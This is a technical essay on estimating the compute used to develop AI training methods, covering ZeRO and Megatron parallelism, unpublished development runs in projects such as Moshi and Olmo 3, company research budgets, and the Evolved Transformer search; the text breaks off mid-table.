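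Training with Adam, an optimizer (the software that turns gradients into updates), takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The parameter and its gradient take 2 bytes each, and Adam uses the other 12 to store a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages, at 4 bytes each. A model with 7.5 billion parameters therefore needs 120 GB on every chip, but the chips in the study had 32 GB.

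ZeRO divides this information among the chips in three stages. With 64 chips, in the first stage each chip keeps the optimizer's numbers for only 1/64 of the parameters, updates those parameters, and sends the new values to the other chips. In the second stage, each chip also keeps only the gradients for its own share. In the third, it also keeps only its share of the parameters, and receives the rest of each layer's parameters just before computing that layer.

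| What the chips divide | Bytes per parameter on each chip | Memory for 7.5 billion parameters | Data sent between chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 120 GB | 1× |
| Optimizer's numbers | 4 + 12/64 | 31.4 GB | 1× |
| Gradients as well | 2 + 14/64 | 16.6 GB | 1× |
| Parameters as well | 16/64 | 1.9 GB | 1.5× |

Every parameter still receives the same update, and nothing in the table depends on what the model learns, so Rajbhandari and colleagues could calculate the third stage's memory savings before implementing it. For the first stage, they also tested how large a model would fit. They had calculated a limit of 7.6 billion parameters on 64 chips, but the largest model that fit had 6.2 billion because training also needs memory for other things.

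Speed is harder to calculate, so the researchers measured it on 400 V100 chips. A model with 100 billion parameters ran at about 38 TFLOP/s per chip. If its sequences were 1,024 tokens long, one step took about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and 43 seconds. The FLOP count includes a second forward pass to recalculate intermediate results.

### Same mathematics, different rounding

Computers round the result of each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Splitting a calculation across chips changes the order. A developer who compares the new method with the old one will see small differences and has to work out whether they come from rounding or from a bug.

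Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, describe a way to find bugs in multi-chip training code with a single training step. They run a trusted version of the program twice on one chip, the second time with tiny random changes to the input. The gap between the two runs shows how far rounding errors should grow. They then run the multi-chip version for one step and flag any differences from the trusted version that are larger than this gap. One bug in tensor parallelism, which splits the matrices inside each layer across chips, made the model look up the wrong vectors for some words. The prediction error took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to drift 3% from the correct value, while the one-step comparison exposed the bug in 54 seconds.

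Jiang and colleagues used a machine with eight chips to detect 14 such bugs in Nvidia's training software, three of them previously unknown. Two of the 14 affected ZeRO, and one of those stopped parameters from updating. Checking that a method is correct can therefore take far less hardware than measuring its speed on hundreds of chips.

Longer runs cannot reliably replace these comparisons. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 61 problems that Amazon's checking system found in software for training five recent models. In 32 cases, training continued with no error message. Comparing one part of training with a trusted reference was the first check to reveal 29 of those 32, and test runs of the full training recipe revealed only one. The test runs did better with faults that crash or stall training, such as running out of memory on long texts. Finding those faults required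 the full model, but the standard test was only 100 steps long.

A short check can still miss rounding errors that build up. FlashAttention computes attention faster and gives mathematically the same result, but training with it in low precision can suddenly collapse. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) explains that the rounding errors are biased in one direction, so they accumulate in the parameters instead of cancelling. A few steps are enough to show that FlashAttention is fast, but not that training will stay stable for several hundred thousand steps.

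### Nine entries without a figure

Barnett marks the compute of 9 of the 36 innovations in the catalogue as negligible. The estimate that compute per innovation grows 2.53-fold a year excludes these nine. They still count among the innovations that developers could have made under a compute cap, and they meet any limit on total operations.

Barnett explains the "negligible" label by mathematical equivalence, but only eight of the 13 entries marked as mathematically equivalent to an older method have that label. The other five range from 1.95 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, for a memory-saving form of attention, to 6.98 × 10²² FLOP, for tensor parallelism. The ninth negligible entry is SentencePiece, which divides text into tokens. Equivalence can't explain its label, because a model that receives different tokens learns something different.

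Tensor parallelism's figure is so high because of what its developers chose to include in their paper. In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) began by measuring the speed of four models with 1.2 to 8.3 billion parameters. They don't give the number of steps, but a hundred steps for each model at the full batch size would have taken about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

They then trained six language models at length to show that larger models perform better. Three resembled GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and three resembled BERT, which fills in missing words. The figures in the table come from the standard formula. The paper does not give the sequence length for the BERT-type models, so their figures are based on an assumed length of 512 tokens.

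| Model | Tokens | Compute (10²¹ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 type, 355 million parameters | 157 billion | 0.3 |
| GPT-2 type, 2.5 billion | 157 billion | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 type, 8.3 billion | 157 billion | 7.8 |
| BERT type, 336 million | 1.05 trillion | 2.1 |
| BERT type, 1.3 billion | 1.05 trillion | 8.2 |
| BERT type, 3.9 billion | 786 billion | 18.4 |
| Total | | 39.2 |

The total is 3.9 × 10²² FLOP, or 5.2 × 10²² including the recalculated forward passes. Either way, the demonstration models account for more than 99.9% of the compute. If Shoeybi and colleagues had stopped after the speed tests, tensor parallelism would probably be the tenth entry with negligible compute.

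Neither total matches the catalogue's 6.98 × 10²² FLOP, but a different calculation comes much closer. According to the training times in the paper, the three GPT-2-type models took about 149,000 GPU hours, which would be 6.99 × 10²² FLOP at the chips' full speed of 130 TFLOP/s. The match may be a coincidence. If it isn't, the catalogue's figure assumes that the chips ran at full speed, when they actually ran at about 20% of it, and leaves out the BERT-type models.

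There is a good case for leaving those three runs out. They tested a second innovation, a new order of operations within each layer that stopped BERT-type models from getting worse as they grew. If each run counts toward the innovation it was meant to test, these three count mainly toward the new ordering.

The ZeRO paper also reports results for a demonstration model, Turing-NLG, which has 17 billion parameters and was trained with ZeRO. Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* announcement gives 300,000 training steps of 512 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, which comes to 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. The catalogue counts none of this compute and marks ZeRO as negligible. Shoeybi and colleagues mention the same model as evidence for tensor parallelism, which it also used. An analyst should either exclude demonstration models from both the ZeRO and tensor parallelism entries, or include them in both and divide Turing-NLG's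 compute between the two.

### An hour on 3,072 chips

PTD-P combines tensor parallelism, data parallelism and pipeline parallelism, which splits a model by layers. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) tested it on models with up to a trillion parameters. Barnett marks the compute used to develop it as negligible and lists a hardware capacity of 479,232 TFLOP/s, the highest in the catalogue.

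The catalogue's capacity figure is too low, because the largest test exceeded it, reaching 502,000 TFLOP/s on 3,072 A100 chips. Narayanan and colleagues give a peak of 312 TFLOP/s per chip for 16-bit numbers, so the capacity was 958,464 TFLOP/s and the test used 52% of it. The catalogue's figure works out at 156 TFLOP/s per chip, which is the A100's peak for TF32, a slower number format. Elsewhere in the same paper, Barnett equates 5,000 TFLOP/s with 16 A100s, or about 312 each.

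The catalogue's figures for ZeRO and tensor parallelism use the 16-bit peak of 125 TFLOP/s for each V100. Three other negligible entries are exact multiples of both 156 and 312 TFLOP/s, so they may also need doubling, depending on how many chips those teams used.

One hour at the listed capacity would be 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, and one hour at the speed the chips reached would be 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. Either is more than the estimate for any of ten innovations that do have a figure in the catalogue, including the Transformer, AdamW and FlashAttention. A single step of the trillion-parameter model took 5.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, including recalculation, according to Narayanan and colleagues' formula. That is more than all the experiments in the Transformer paper used.

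"Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM" doesn't report how many steps were run, but its tables can be used to estimate the compute. Running all ten models in the main table for one step takes a total of 9.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Doing the same for the twelve configurations in a comparison between PTD-P and ZeRO takes another 1.5 × 10²⁰. If each configuration ran for 10 to 100 steps, the total is between 2.4 × 10²¹ and 2.4 × 10²² FLOP. Smaller tests on fewer chips would add a little more.

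The tests still used less than 1% of the compute needed for the training run they made unnecessary. Narayanan and colleagues calculated from the measured speed that a full run of the largest model would take 84 days, or about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A developer with 384 chips could not have seen most of PTD-P's advantage over ZeRO, even by testing for months. On a 175-billion-parameter model, PTD-P was only 6% faster than ZeRO on 384 chips. On 1,536 chips, with the same batch size, it was more than three times as fast, because communication between chips had become a bottleneck for ZeRO. The developer could have estimated the communication time from a mathematical model, but Narayanan and colleagues considered that too hard for their network and measured it instead.

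### What to record

Entering zero is good enough for adding up compute or electricity across many innovations. The catalogue's figures sum to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so even the high estimate for PTD-P would raise the total by only 1.6%. Zero is a poor choice for comparing innovations, because it puts PTD-P below the Transformer even though testing PTD-P probably took at least 60 times as much compute. Zero also can't be included in a growth trend, because fitting the trend requires taking logarithms.

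A range with a stated number of steps works for both purposes. It is also the right entry for judging whether a project would have fitted under a limit on total operations, because whether PTD-P would have fitted under 10²² FLOP depends on how many steps the team ran. The guess of 10 to 100 steps is crude, but readers can replace it with a better one.

To assess a limit on hardware, the analyst needs the capacity used rather than the total operations. The two measures can rank innovations very differently. Of the 23 entries that list a capacity, the eight highest are all mathematically equivalent methods, and five of those eight have negligible compute. However, the listed capacity is that of the largest cluster a team used, not the smallest that would have been enough. The two may be close for a method whose benefit appears only on thousands of chips, but a few chips may be enough for a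 method that mainly saves memory.

These methods don't change the model, so it makes sense to exclude them when estimating how much training it takes to show that a change improves a model. But an analyst who excludes them should not describe the result as typical of all innovations. Excluding the nine entries with negligible training compute raises the catalogue's median from about 1.2 × 10²¹ to 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

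For most purposes, the best record lists the range and the capacity side by side, with any demonstration models on a separate line. For PTD-P, that would be 2.4 × 10²¹ to 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, 958,464 TFLOP/s and no demonstration models.

None of these figures measures how large a training run must be before the method is useful. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes a 530-billion-parameter model trained on 270 billion tokens, or about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, with software built around ZeRO and tensor parallelism. That compute should not count toward developing either method, for the same reason that other final runs should not. But developers who can't afford large runs have little use for some of these methods.

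Narayanan and colleagues found that tensor parallelism alone works well up to about 20 billion parameters on servers with eight A100s, so PTD-P is worth using only above that size. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, the number used for GPT-3, takes 3.6 × 10²² FLOP. A developer limited to 10²² FLOP per project might be able to run the tests for PTD-P but not train a model large enough to need it. ZeRO is useful to much smaller developers, because ordinary data parallelism ran out of memory at 1.4 billion parameters on the chips of the time.

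## Estimating the runs that were never published

Every estimate so far starts from published runs, but most runs are never published. Outsiders cannot count the missing runs individually. They can roughly correct for them using logs or budgets that a few organisations have published, which show how much compute such runs take.

### What papers leave out

Papers usually omit four kinds of run. Debugging runs check that the training code works. Failed runs produce a model too poor to be informative, because of a bug or a bad setting. Papers tend to report only the best tuning runs and omit the rest. Runs of abandoned designs work as intended, but the team decides from the results to try something else.

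Hugging Face warns in its playbook that published reports "only show what worked". The omissions it lists include debugging at 2 a.m., sudden jumps in the prediction error and a bug in tensor parallelism. According to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a blog summary of the playbook, ablations and debugging for SmolLM3 took more than 160,000 GPU hours. The team also had to restart the final run after training on a trillion tokens, which would have taken about 25,000 GPU hours at the main run's average rate.

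Those 160,000 hours equal 58% of SmolLM3's main run, which took 276,480 GPU hours, but 37% of the two combined. Some published figures compare development with the final run and others compare it with the total, so it helps to check which one a source uses.

In a much older example, the unpublished part was far larger. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) reports logs of all the training behind LISA, a model that analyses the grammar of sentences. Over 172 days, the project ran 4,789 jobs in 123 small searches for good settings. The shortest job crashed after three minutes and the longest lasted nine days. All the jobs together took 239,942 GPU hours, equivalent to about 60 GPUs running constantly for half a year.

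Training LISA once took 120 GPU hours, so the project used 2,000 times as much compute as its final training run. For SmolLM3, the ratio is 1.6. Much of that gap comes from the size of the final run, because a team can train a 120-hour model thousands of times but not a model like SmolLM3.

### Where Moshi's compute went

Kyutai's Moshi project has the most detailed public record of this kind. It took 3.26 million GPU hours on H100 chips, more than DeepSeek reported for the full training of DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model. Kyutai's log of 3,534 runs covers everything except the text model, Helium. For Helium, Kyutai gave only the total compute and the compute of the final run.

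López-Rauhut and colleagues sorted the compute by purpose. The GPU years in the table follow from their percentages.

| Purpose | Share of compute | GPU years |
|---|---|---|
| Design and tuning, including discarded directions | 71% | 264 |
| Ablations and safety analyses | 11% | 41 |
| Failed runs | about 10% | 37 |
| Debugging | 3.9% | 15 |
| Final training | under 4% | 14 |

Helium took 14% of the project's compute, and its final run took 15.5% of that, or 2.2% of the project. That run made up 57% of all final training compute, so a more precise estimate for final training as a whole is about 3.8% of the project, slightly less than debugging used.

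The "failed" category contains only runs that performed so badly that the researchers could not use them even to choose settings. If a design trained properly but lost to a better one, its runs are in the first row. Most of the compute for rejected ideas is therefore in the 71%, but the log does not show how much of the 71% it makes up.

López-Rauhut and colleagues also divided each run's compute into training, validation and evaluation. Validation, which checks the model on held-out data during the run, took 2.8% of the compute, and evaluation took 7.2%. About a quarter of the evaluation compute went into generating samples for people to judge. For a speech model like Moshi, an estimate that counts only training operations would therefore miss about a tenth of the compute, though evaluation takes a smaller share in most text-model ablations.

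### Looking for the large runs first

In Moshi's log, 13% of the runs, or about 460, used 89% of the compute. Nearly all of these took more than a GPU month each. The 19 largest runs, each longer than three GPU years, used 30% of the compute. The 42% of runs that took less than a GPU day used a negligible amount in total.

An estimator should therefore look for unpublished large runs before worrying about the number of small ones. Only four of Kyutai's 1,472 failed runs took more than a GPU year. The average failed run took about nine GPU days, compared with half a GPU year for the average ablation. Missing every failed run would make an estimate of the project's compute about 10% too low, a much smaller error than missing the 19 largest runs would cause.

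Some of the large runs were probably full-length attempts at the main model. Pre-training for the main model took 130 GPU years, or 35% of the project's compute, and the final run took about five of those years. Runs of more than five GPU years made up 43% of the 130 GPU years, so there were at most 11 of them. Large runs are more likely than small ones to be publicly documented, for example by the release of an earlier version or a remark in an appendix about a model that became unstable.

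This advice works less well for innovations in the later stages of training. None of Moshi's fine-tuning runs took more than a GPU month, and two-thirds of the fine-tuning compute went into runs of less than a GPU week. For a fine-tuning method, there may be no large run to find, and the estimate depends on how many runs the team did.

### Why the final run's share varies within one project

The share of compute that went into the final run varies widely across the parts of Moshi. The last column of the table is the inverse of that share.

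| Part and training stage | Final run's share | Total compute per unit of final run |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | 0.9% | 111 |
| Main model, pre-training | 3.9% | 26 |
| Main model, post-training | 0.9% | 111 |
| Main model, fine-tuning | 2.0% | 50 |
| Data generator, post-training | 10.6% | 9 |
| Data generator, fine-tuning | 8.2% | 12 |
| Helium, the text model | 15.5% | 6.5 |

The tokenizer turns sound into tokens and back. López-Rauhut and colleagues put the ratio for the main model as a whole at about 40, which is higher than the 26 for pre-training partly because the early experimentation phase had no final run of its own.

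They attribute the differences to novelty. Helium is a standard language model, and years of earlier research had shown which settings work. Its developers could also use scaling laws to predict a large model's performance from small ones. Speech-to-speech models had no comparable research behind them, so Kyutai had to do more of its testing at full size. López-Rauhut and colleagues give the same reason for Moshi's low share compared with other projects, and add that accounts of other projects often omit experimentation and debugging.

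The explanation is plausible, but the comparison with Helium is weaker than it looks. Helium's runs are not in the log, and a total that a laboratory supplies afterwards may omit some crashes and short trials that a log would include, which would make Helium's share look higher. The data generator, which Kyutai adapted from the main model, is a better test because its runs are in the log. Its shares are also well above the main model's.

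### Olmo 3 by stage

Olmo 3 is a reason to doubt that novelty explains everything. Morrison and colleagues classified its GPU hours as either final runs or development, which includes tuning, failed runs, ablations and experiments with the mix of training text. In the table, mid-training includes the final runs that trained the models to handle longer texts.

| Stage | Total GPU hours | Final runs | Development's share |
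|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 300,000 | 21,000 | 92.9% |
| Preference optimisation | 67,000 | 2,000 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, training | 503,000 | 36,000 | 92.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, generating text | 910,000 | 80,000 | 91.3% |
| Total | 8,335,000 | 1,485,000 | 82.2% |

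Mid-training continues pre-training on a smaller, carefully chosen set of texts. Preference optimisation teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Neither method was new when the Allen Institute for AI built Olmo 3, yet the two have the highest development shares. Morrison and colleagues explain that the final preference optimisation runs were small and that the team tried many candidates. A low share for the final run can therefore mean that the work was new, or only that the final run was short enough to repeat many times.

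Total compute was 3.2 times the compute of the final runs in pre-training and 40 times in mid-training, so the overall ratio of 5.6 describes neither stage well. The 3.2 figure is more relevant to the catalogue, which covers pre-training innovations.

The totals exclude another 4.9 million GPU hours, which the team used to generate synthetic training data on a different type of chip. Morrison and colleagues report these hours separately because an hour on that chip is a different amount of computation from an hour on an H100.

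### A figure that changed in the retelling

The Olmo 3 study describes 82.2% as an increase from about 50% of total compute in an earlier Olmo project. But the original source for that earlier figure, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), found that the impact of development was about half that of training, not half of the total. Development used 459 megawatt-hours of electricity and the full training runs used 913, so development took a third of the total. It took 41% of the GPU hours, or 680,000 out of 1.65 million.

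López-Rauhut and colleagues cite the same source correctly, attributing two-thirds of the impact to training. The Olmo 3 study and the 2025 study have the same lead author, so even researchers who know the data well can mix up the two comparisons.

The 913 megawatt-hours that the 2025 study labels "final" also include about 84 used for six models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting those models as development raises development's share of the energy from 33% to 40%.

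With the original figures, development's share of GPU hours doubled between the two projects, from 41% to 82%, which is a larger change than the Olmo 3 study reports. Part of the increase comes from new stages such as reinforcement learning, each of which needed its own experiments. But development's share of pre-training alone was 68.5% in Olmo 3, so the new stages cannot explain the whole increase.

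The earlier project also supports looking for large runs first. About 70% of its development energy went into models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, the two largest sizes the institute trained.

### What company budgets add

Frontier companies do not publish development logs, but some have disclosed their spending. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, reported their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared those figures with the estimated cost of the final runs for each company's released models. They assumed that a company pays for a model's research some months before release, so they matched each spending period with models released one quarter later. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024.

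| Company | Research compute spending | Final runs' share | Total per unit of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

The shares are less certain than one decimal place suggests. Denain and Wu had to calculate the cost of each final run from an estimate of its FLOP, a guess about utilisation, and a rental price between $1.50 and $3.00 per GPU hour. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, whose compute is poorly known. Without Hailuo's training runs, the share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% range from 6.4% to 23.5%. This share is too low because the total still includes spending on Hailuo research.

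Z.ai's figure is probably off in the other direction. The reported spending covers fees to outside computing services but not the hardware Z.ai owns. If Z.ai did some of its research on that hardware, the true total is higher, and the final runs are a smaller share of it.

Denain and Wu asked whether companies behind the frontier would need fewer experiments, because they can learn from the leaders. This idea resembles the novelty explanation for Moshi. MiniMax's higher share fits it, but Z.ai's share does not, and Denain and Wu concluded that three companies are too few to settle the question.

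### Why spending is not FLOP

A company pays for an hour of chip time whether the chip is busy or idle. Research runs usually have lower utilisation than final runs, because teams stop and restart them, debug them and spend less effort making them fast. A dollar spent on research therefore buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training.

Let *s* be the final runs' share of spending and *r* the utilisation of research runs divided by that of final runs. If both kinds of run use the same chips at the same price, then

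final runs' share of FLOP = s / (s + (1 − s) × r)

Nobody outside these companies knows *r*. If it were one half, OpenAI's share would rise from 9.6% of spending to 17.5% of FLOP, and MiniMax's would rise from 22.6% to 37%. OpenAI's ratio of total to final compute would fall from 10 to 5.7.

GPU hours have the same weakness. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, one group of chips generated text and another used it to update the model. Morrison and colleagues report that the second group spent about 75% of its time waiting for the first. Those hours count in full towards the 82.2%, although the chips performed few operations during them.

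In the Moshi study, López-Rauhut and colleagues multiply an assumed GPU utilisation of 95% by the chip's maximum power to estimate electricity use. The chip-time formula needs a different figure, the fraction of peak speed, and using 95% there would make the result two to three times too high. At a more typical 30–50% of peak speed, Moshi's 3.26 million GPU hours come to between 3.5 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

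### Multiplying the wrong thing

An analyst who has added up the compute used for a paper's ablations may want to multiply the total to account for unpublished runs. The obvious multiplier is the inverse of the share of a project's compute that went into final training. For Moshi, that share was 3.8%, which gives a multiplier of 26.

But 26 is the ratio of total compute to the compute used in the final runs. Ablations are separate from the final runs, and in Moshi's case they were larger. Multiplying Moshi's 41 GPU years of ablations and safety analyses by 26 gives almost 1,080 GPU years, nearly three times what the whole project used.

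The Moshi paper reports the ablations, the safety analyses and the final models, which together took about 15% of the project's compute. The whole project therefore used roughly seven times as much compute as its published runs.

For a single innovation, that ratio should exclude final runs. Removing them from both sides gives 358 GPU years of research for 41 GPU years of ablations, or about 8.7 to 1.

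Both ratios come from one project and may not transfer to others. Moshi was a new kind of model from a new laboratory, and its ablations, which mostly came after the final model, were unusually large. If Kyutai had produced the same evidence with a tenth of the ablation compute, the project would have used 335 GPU years, and the ratio of research to ablations would have been 78 instead of 8.7, even though the unpublished research would have been the same. A multiplier for ablations works only if the other team used compute for ablations about as liberally as Kyutai did.

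We cannot calculate a second ratio from Olmo 3, because Morrison and colleagues count ablations as part of development and don't report a separate figure for them. The company budgets are even less detailed.

The ratio of 8.7 also includes too much compute for most purposes. The 71% for design and tuning covers every direction the Moshi team explored, including ideas unrelated to the one an analyst is studying. If only runs that tested the innovation count, the analyst should leave out much of this work. At the opposite extreme, the analyst could assume that the paper reports every useful run and omits only debugging and failures. Those took almost 14% of Moshi's compute, so the correction would be a factor of 1.16.

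For load balancing, these two assumptions raise the published 1.86 × 10²³ FLOP to between 2.2 × 10²³ and 1.6 × 10²⁴. The true total could be higher still, since a team with small ablations could have left far more compute unpublished. It is better to publish the counted total and this range separately than to combine them, because the range relies on a speech model from Paris rather than on DeepSeek's own report, the source of the count.

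The ratio between two innovations' compute is a safer estimate than either total. If the same multiplier applies to load balancing and multi-token prediction, it cancels out and their ratio stays at 3. But the multipliers may differ, because DeepSeek may have found one method on the first try and the other after months of work. The published ablations would not show this difference.

### What researchers have to disclose

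Better disclosure would make much of this guesswork unnecessary. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest AI research conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist with every paper. Under its guidelines on compute, authors should give the amount used for each run, estimate the total, and disclose whether the full project used more than the paper reports, for example on preliminary or failed experiments.

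For the last item, authors need to disclose only whether they used more compute than they reported, not how much more, so a team that used 10% more can give the same answer as one that used 25 times as much. Authors may also answer "no" to the whole question if they give a reason, and according to the template, this is generally not grounds for rejection. Papers submitted without the checklist are rejected.

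NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, an older form from a language research conference, was more useful on one point. The 2021 checklist asked for the average running time of each model and the exact number of training runs in a search for settings. Multiplying the two gives a fair estimate of the tuning compute if the search used the same kind of run as the reported results.

Strubell and colleagues wanted papers to report training time and how sensitive a model is to its settings, which would indicate how much tuning it needed. Morrison and colleagues suggest that developers who will not publish a full account should at least state development compute as a multiple of the final run's compute. For a single innovation, it would be more useful to report the compute of all the runs that tested the idea, divided by the compute of those in the paper. A team that had labelled each run in its log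 with its purpose could calculate this ratio in an afternoon.

### Using a total budget as a ceiling

Even without a log, an analyst can check whether a set of corrected estimates is possible. The innovations a laboratory developed in a given period cannot have used more compute than the laboratory had. If *R* is the compute available for research and *P* is the total compute used in the laboratory's published ablations, the average multiplier cannot exceed *R*/*P*.

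A crude upper bound, based only on the size of the cluster and the length of the project, can expose a mistaken estimate. Kyutai developed Moshi over nine months on a cluster of 127 servers with eight H100s each, or 1,016 chips, which could have supplied at most 762 GPU years in that time. The true total was 372 GPU years. An outsider could have rejected the mistaken estimate of 1,080 because it exceeds the cluster's maximum.

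This ceiling is not quite complete, because Kyutai also rented servers elsewhere for three months, which López-Rauhut and colleagues mention but lacked the data to include. To reach 1,080 GPU years, Kyutai would have needed more than 1,200 extra chips for those three months, more than doubling its capacity.

If a company reports only its spending, the analyst has to convert dollars to FLOP and should choose values that make the ceiling high, so that it excludes only impossible estimates. MiniMax's $141 million would buy 94 million GPU hours at $1.50 each. On H800 chips at 35% utilisation, that comes to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the estimates for all of MiniMax's innovations in that year added up to more, at least one would have to be too high.

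DeepSeek has published no budget, so the best available substitute is the Interconnects newsletter's guess that the experiments took 6.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek's large tests of load balancing, multi-token prediction and 8-bit training took about 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP in total, so the average multiplier could be at most 11 to 21. A multiplier of 26 would give 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the range. A multiplier of 8.7 would give 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which fits under the lower figure but would leave little of it for anything else DeepSeek tried. So 8.7 looks high as an average for DeepSeek, though a guess is a weak basis for ruling it out.

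For the check to work, the analyst has to divide the compute for shared baselines among the innovations that used them, for instance by the Shapley value, so that each baseline counts only once. The sum has to leave out ideas from other organisations, since their compute came from other budgets. The estimates also have to cover the same period as the budget, because the first trials of a method may have been run in an earlier year.

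The estimates for a laboratory's successful innovations can add up to less than its total research compute and still be too high. That total also covers other models, synthetic data and ideas that never worked, so the sum should be well below it. How far below depends on how often the laboratory's ideas fail, and companies do not publish that rate.

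## Assigning the cost of an automated search

In an automated search, a program proposes candidate designs, trains and scores each one, and records the result. The analyst can use these records to see how often ideas fail, rather than guess at unpublished runs, but still has to decide how much of the losing candidates' compute to assign to the winner.

The best-known example is the search at Google that found the Evolved Transformer, a variant of the Transformer. It was an evolutionary search, which creates new designs by altering the best ones so far. It trained about 15,000 candidates for a total of 979 million steps. More than 13,000 scored too badly to pass the first cut-off. Training every candidate for 240,000 steps, as the search did with the best ones, would have taken 3.6 billion steps.

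### The Evolved Transformer dispute

In 2019, Strubell and colleagues estimated that this search had emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO₂ equivalent, about five times their figure for a car over its lifetime, including fuel. Newspapers and magazines then reported the search's emissions as those of training a single model, perhaps partly because the paper's summary table listed the search under the heading "Training one model".

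Strubell and colleagues knew the number of steps and took the time per step from the training of the big Transformer. At that rate, 979 million steps take 274,120 hours on eight P100 chips, or 2.19 million chip hours. They multiplied the hours by the power draw, the overhead of an average data centre and the average emissions of US electricity.

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put the search's emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower than the earlier estimate. Most of the team worked at Google, and it included all three researchers who had published the search. They had an interest in a low figure, but they also knew how the search had worked. They concede that the original paper scattered the necessary details over several subsections.

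The largest correction is for the size of the candidates. To save compute, the search used a proxy, a smaller training task that stands in for the real one. The candidates were about the size of the base Transformer, not the big one, and trained on batches of 4,096 tokens instead of 32,768. The table applies the corrections one at a time.

| Correction | Emissions fall by a factor of | Remaining emissions |
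|---|---|---|
| None (the 2019 estimate) | | 284 tonnes |
| Base-size model | 2.3 | 122 tonnes |
| Smaller batches | 8 | 15.2 tonnes |
| Google's TPU v2 chips instead of P100s | 3.3 | 4.6 tonnes |
| Google's data centre | 1.4 | 3.2 tonnes |

The assumption of full-size training therefore made the estimate 18.7 times too high, and the assumed hardware and data centre made it another 4.7 times too high. In tonnes, the amount due to each error depends on which is corrected first. Correcting the size first removes 269 of the 281 tonnes, whereas correcting the hardware and data centre first removes 224 and leaves 57 for the size.

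For a compute estimate, only the size matters, because a more efficient chip or data centre saves electricity without changing the number of operations. Patterson and colleagues put the search at 2.91 × 10²¹ FLOP and one training of the big Transformer at 1.61 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The 2019 assumption amounts to 3,263 such trainings, or 5.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is 18 times their figure for the search.

The standard formula gives 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for the search, about half of Google's figure. Google's count for the big Transformer is also well above the formula's, so Google's measuring software probably counts operations that the formula leaves out.

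Strubell and colleagues' own table contained a clue to the error. A separate row listed the search at 32,623 hours on a single TPU v2, based on the time the smaller model needed, but gave no emissions figure because the chip's power draw was not public. Google later published almost the same number of hours, 32,633. Together, the table's TPU and P100 rows implied that the same search took 67 times as many hours on P100s as on TPUs, although the TPU's peak speed is only about 2.4 times as high.

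### What the losing candidates add

A candidate that trained for 240,000 steps used about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Counting only the winning candidate's trial therefore gives an estimate about 4,000 times lower than counting the whole search.

The compute used to develop the winning design includes the whole search. Every candidate ran for the same purpose, and the losing candidates' scores helped decide which designs the program would alter next. Because the search was not meant to develop 15,000 innovations, an analyst would be wrong to treat each of the 15,000 candidates as a separate one, which would make the Shapley value assign the winner only the compute for its own run.

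The compute required can be far lower than the compute the search used. Someone who already knows the design can confirm it by training one Transformer and one Evolved Transformer, which takes 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or less than 1% of the search's compute. Someone who doesn't know the design has to search for it, but could do so with less compute. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) describes a method that avoids training each candidate from scratch. It needed about 874 times fewer update steps than the evolutionary search, and the design it found did slightly better than the Evolved Transformer in three of four comparisons. The two methods' steps differ in size, so price may be a better guide. One search with the 2021 method cost about $1,250, compared with up to $150,000 for the evolutionary search.

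A search's compute is also a poor guide to the value of what it finds. The search that found Primer, a later design, took 1,146 TPU v2 days, 16% fewer than the 1,360 for the Evolved Transformer. According to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), Primer matched the original Transformer's quality while running 4.2 times as fast, compared with about 1.3 times as fast for the Evolved Transformer.

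The search may use less compute than other parts of the work. *Primer* (2021) reports a search that took 27,500 hours on TPU v2 chips and two large pre-training runs that together took 143,600 hours on newer TPU v4 chips. Counting only the search would miss most of the compute the paper reports.

### Spreading a search over later runs

Developers can use the design found by one search in many training runs. Let S be the compute used by the search, n the number of later training runs that use the design, and s the compute each of those runs saves compared with the old design. Assigning the whole search to the first run adds S to that run's total and nothing to the others. Dividing it equally adds S/n to each run. The search saves compute overall once n × s exceeds S.

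Training the Evolved Transformer to translate English into German took 1.03 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The table shows how much compute the search adds to such a run.

| Runs using the design | Search compute per run (FLOP) | Compared with the run itself |
|---|---|---|
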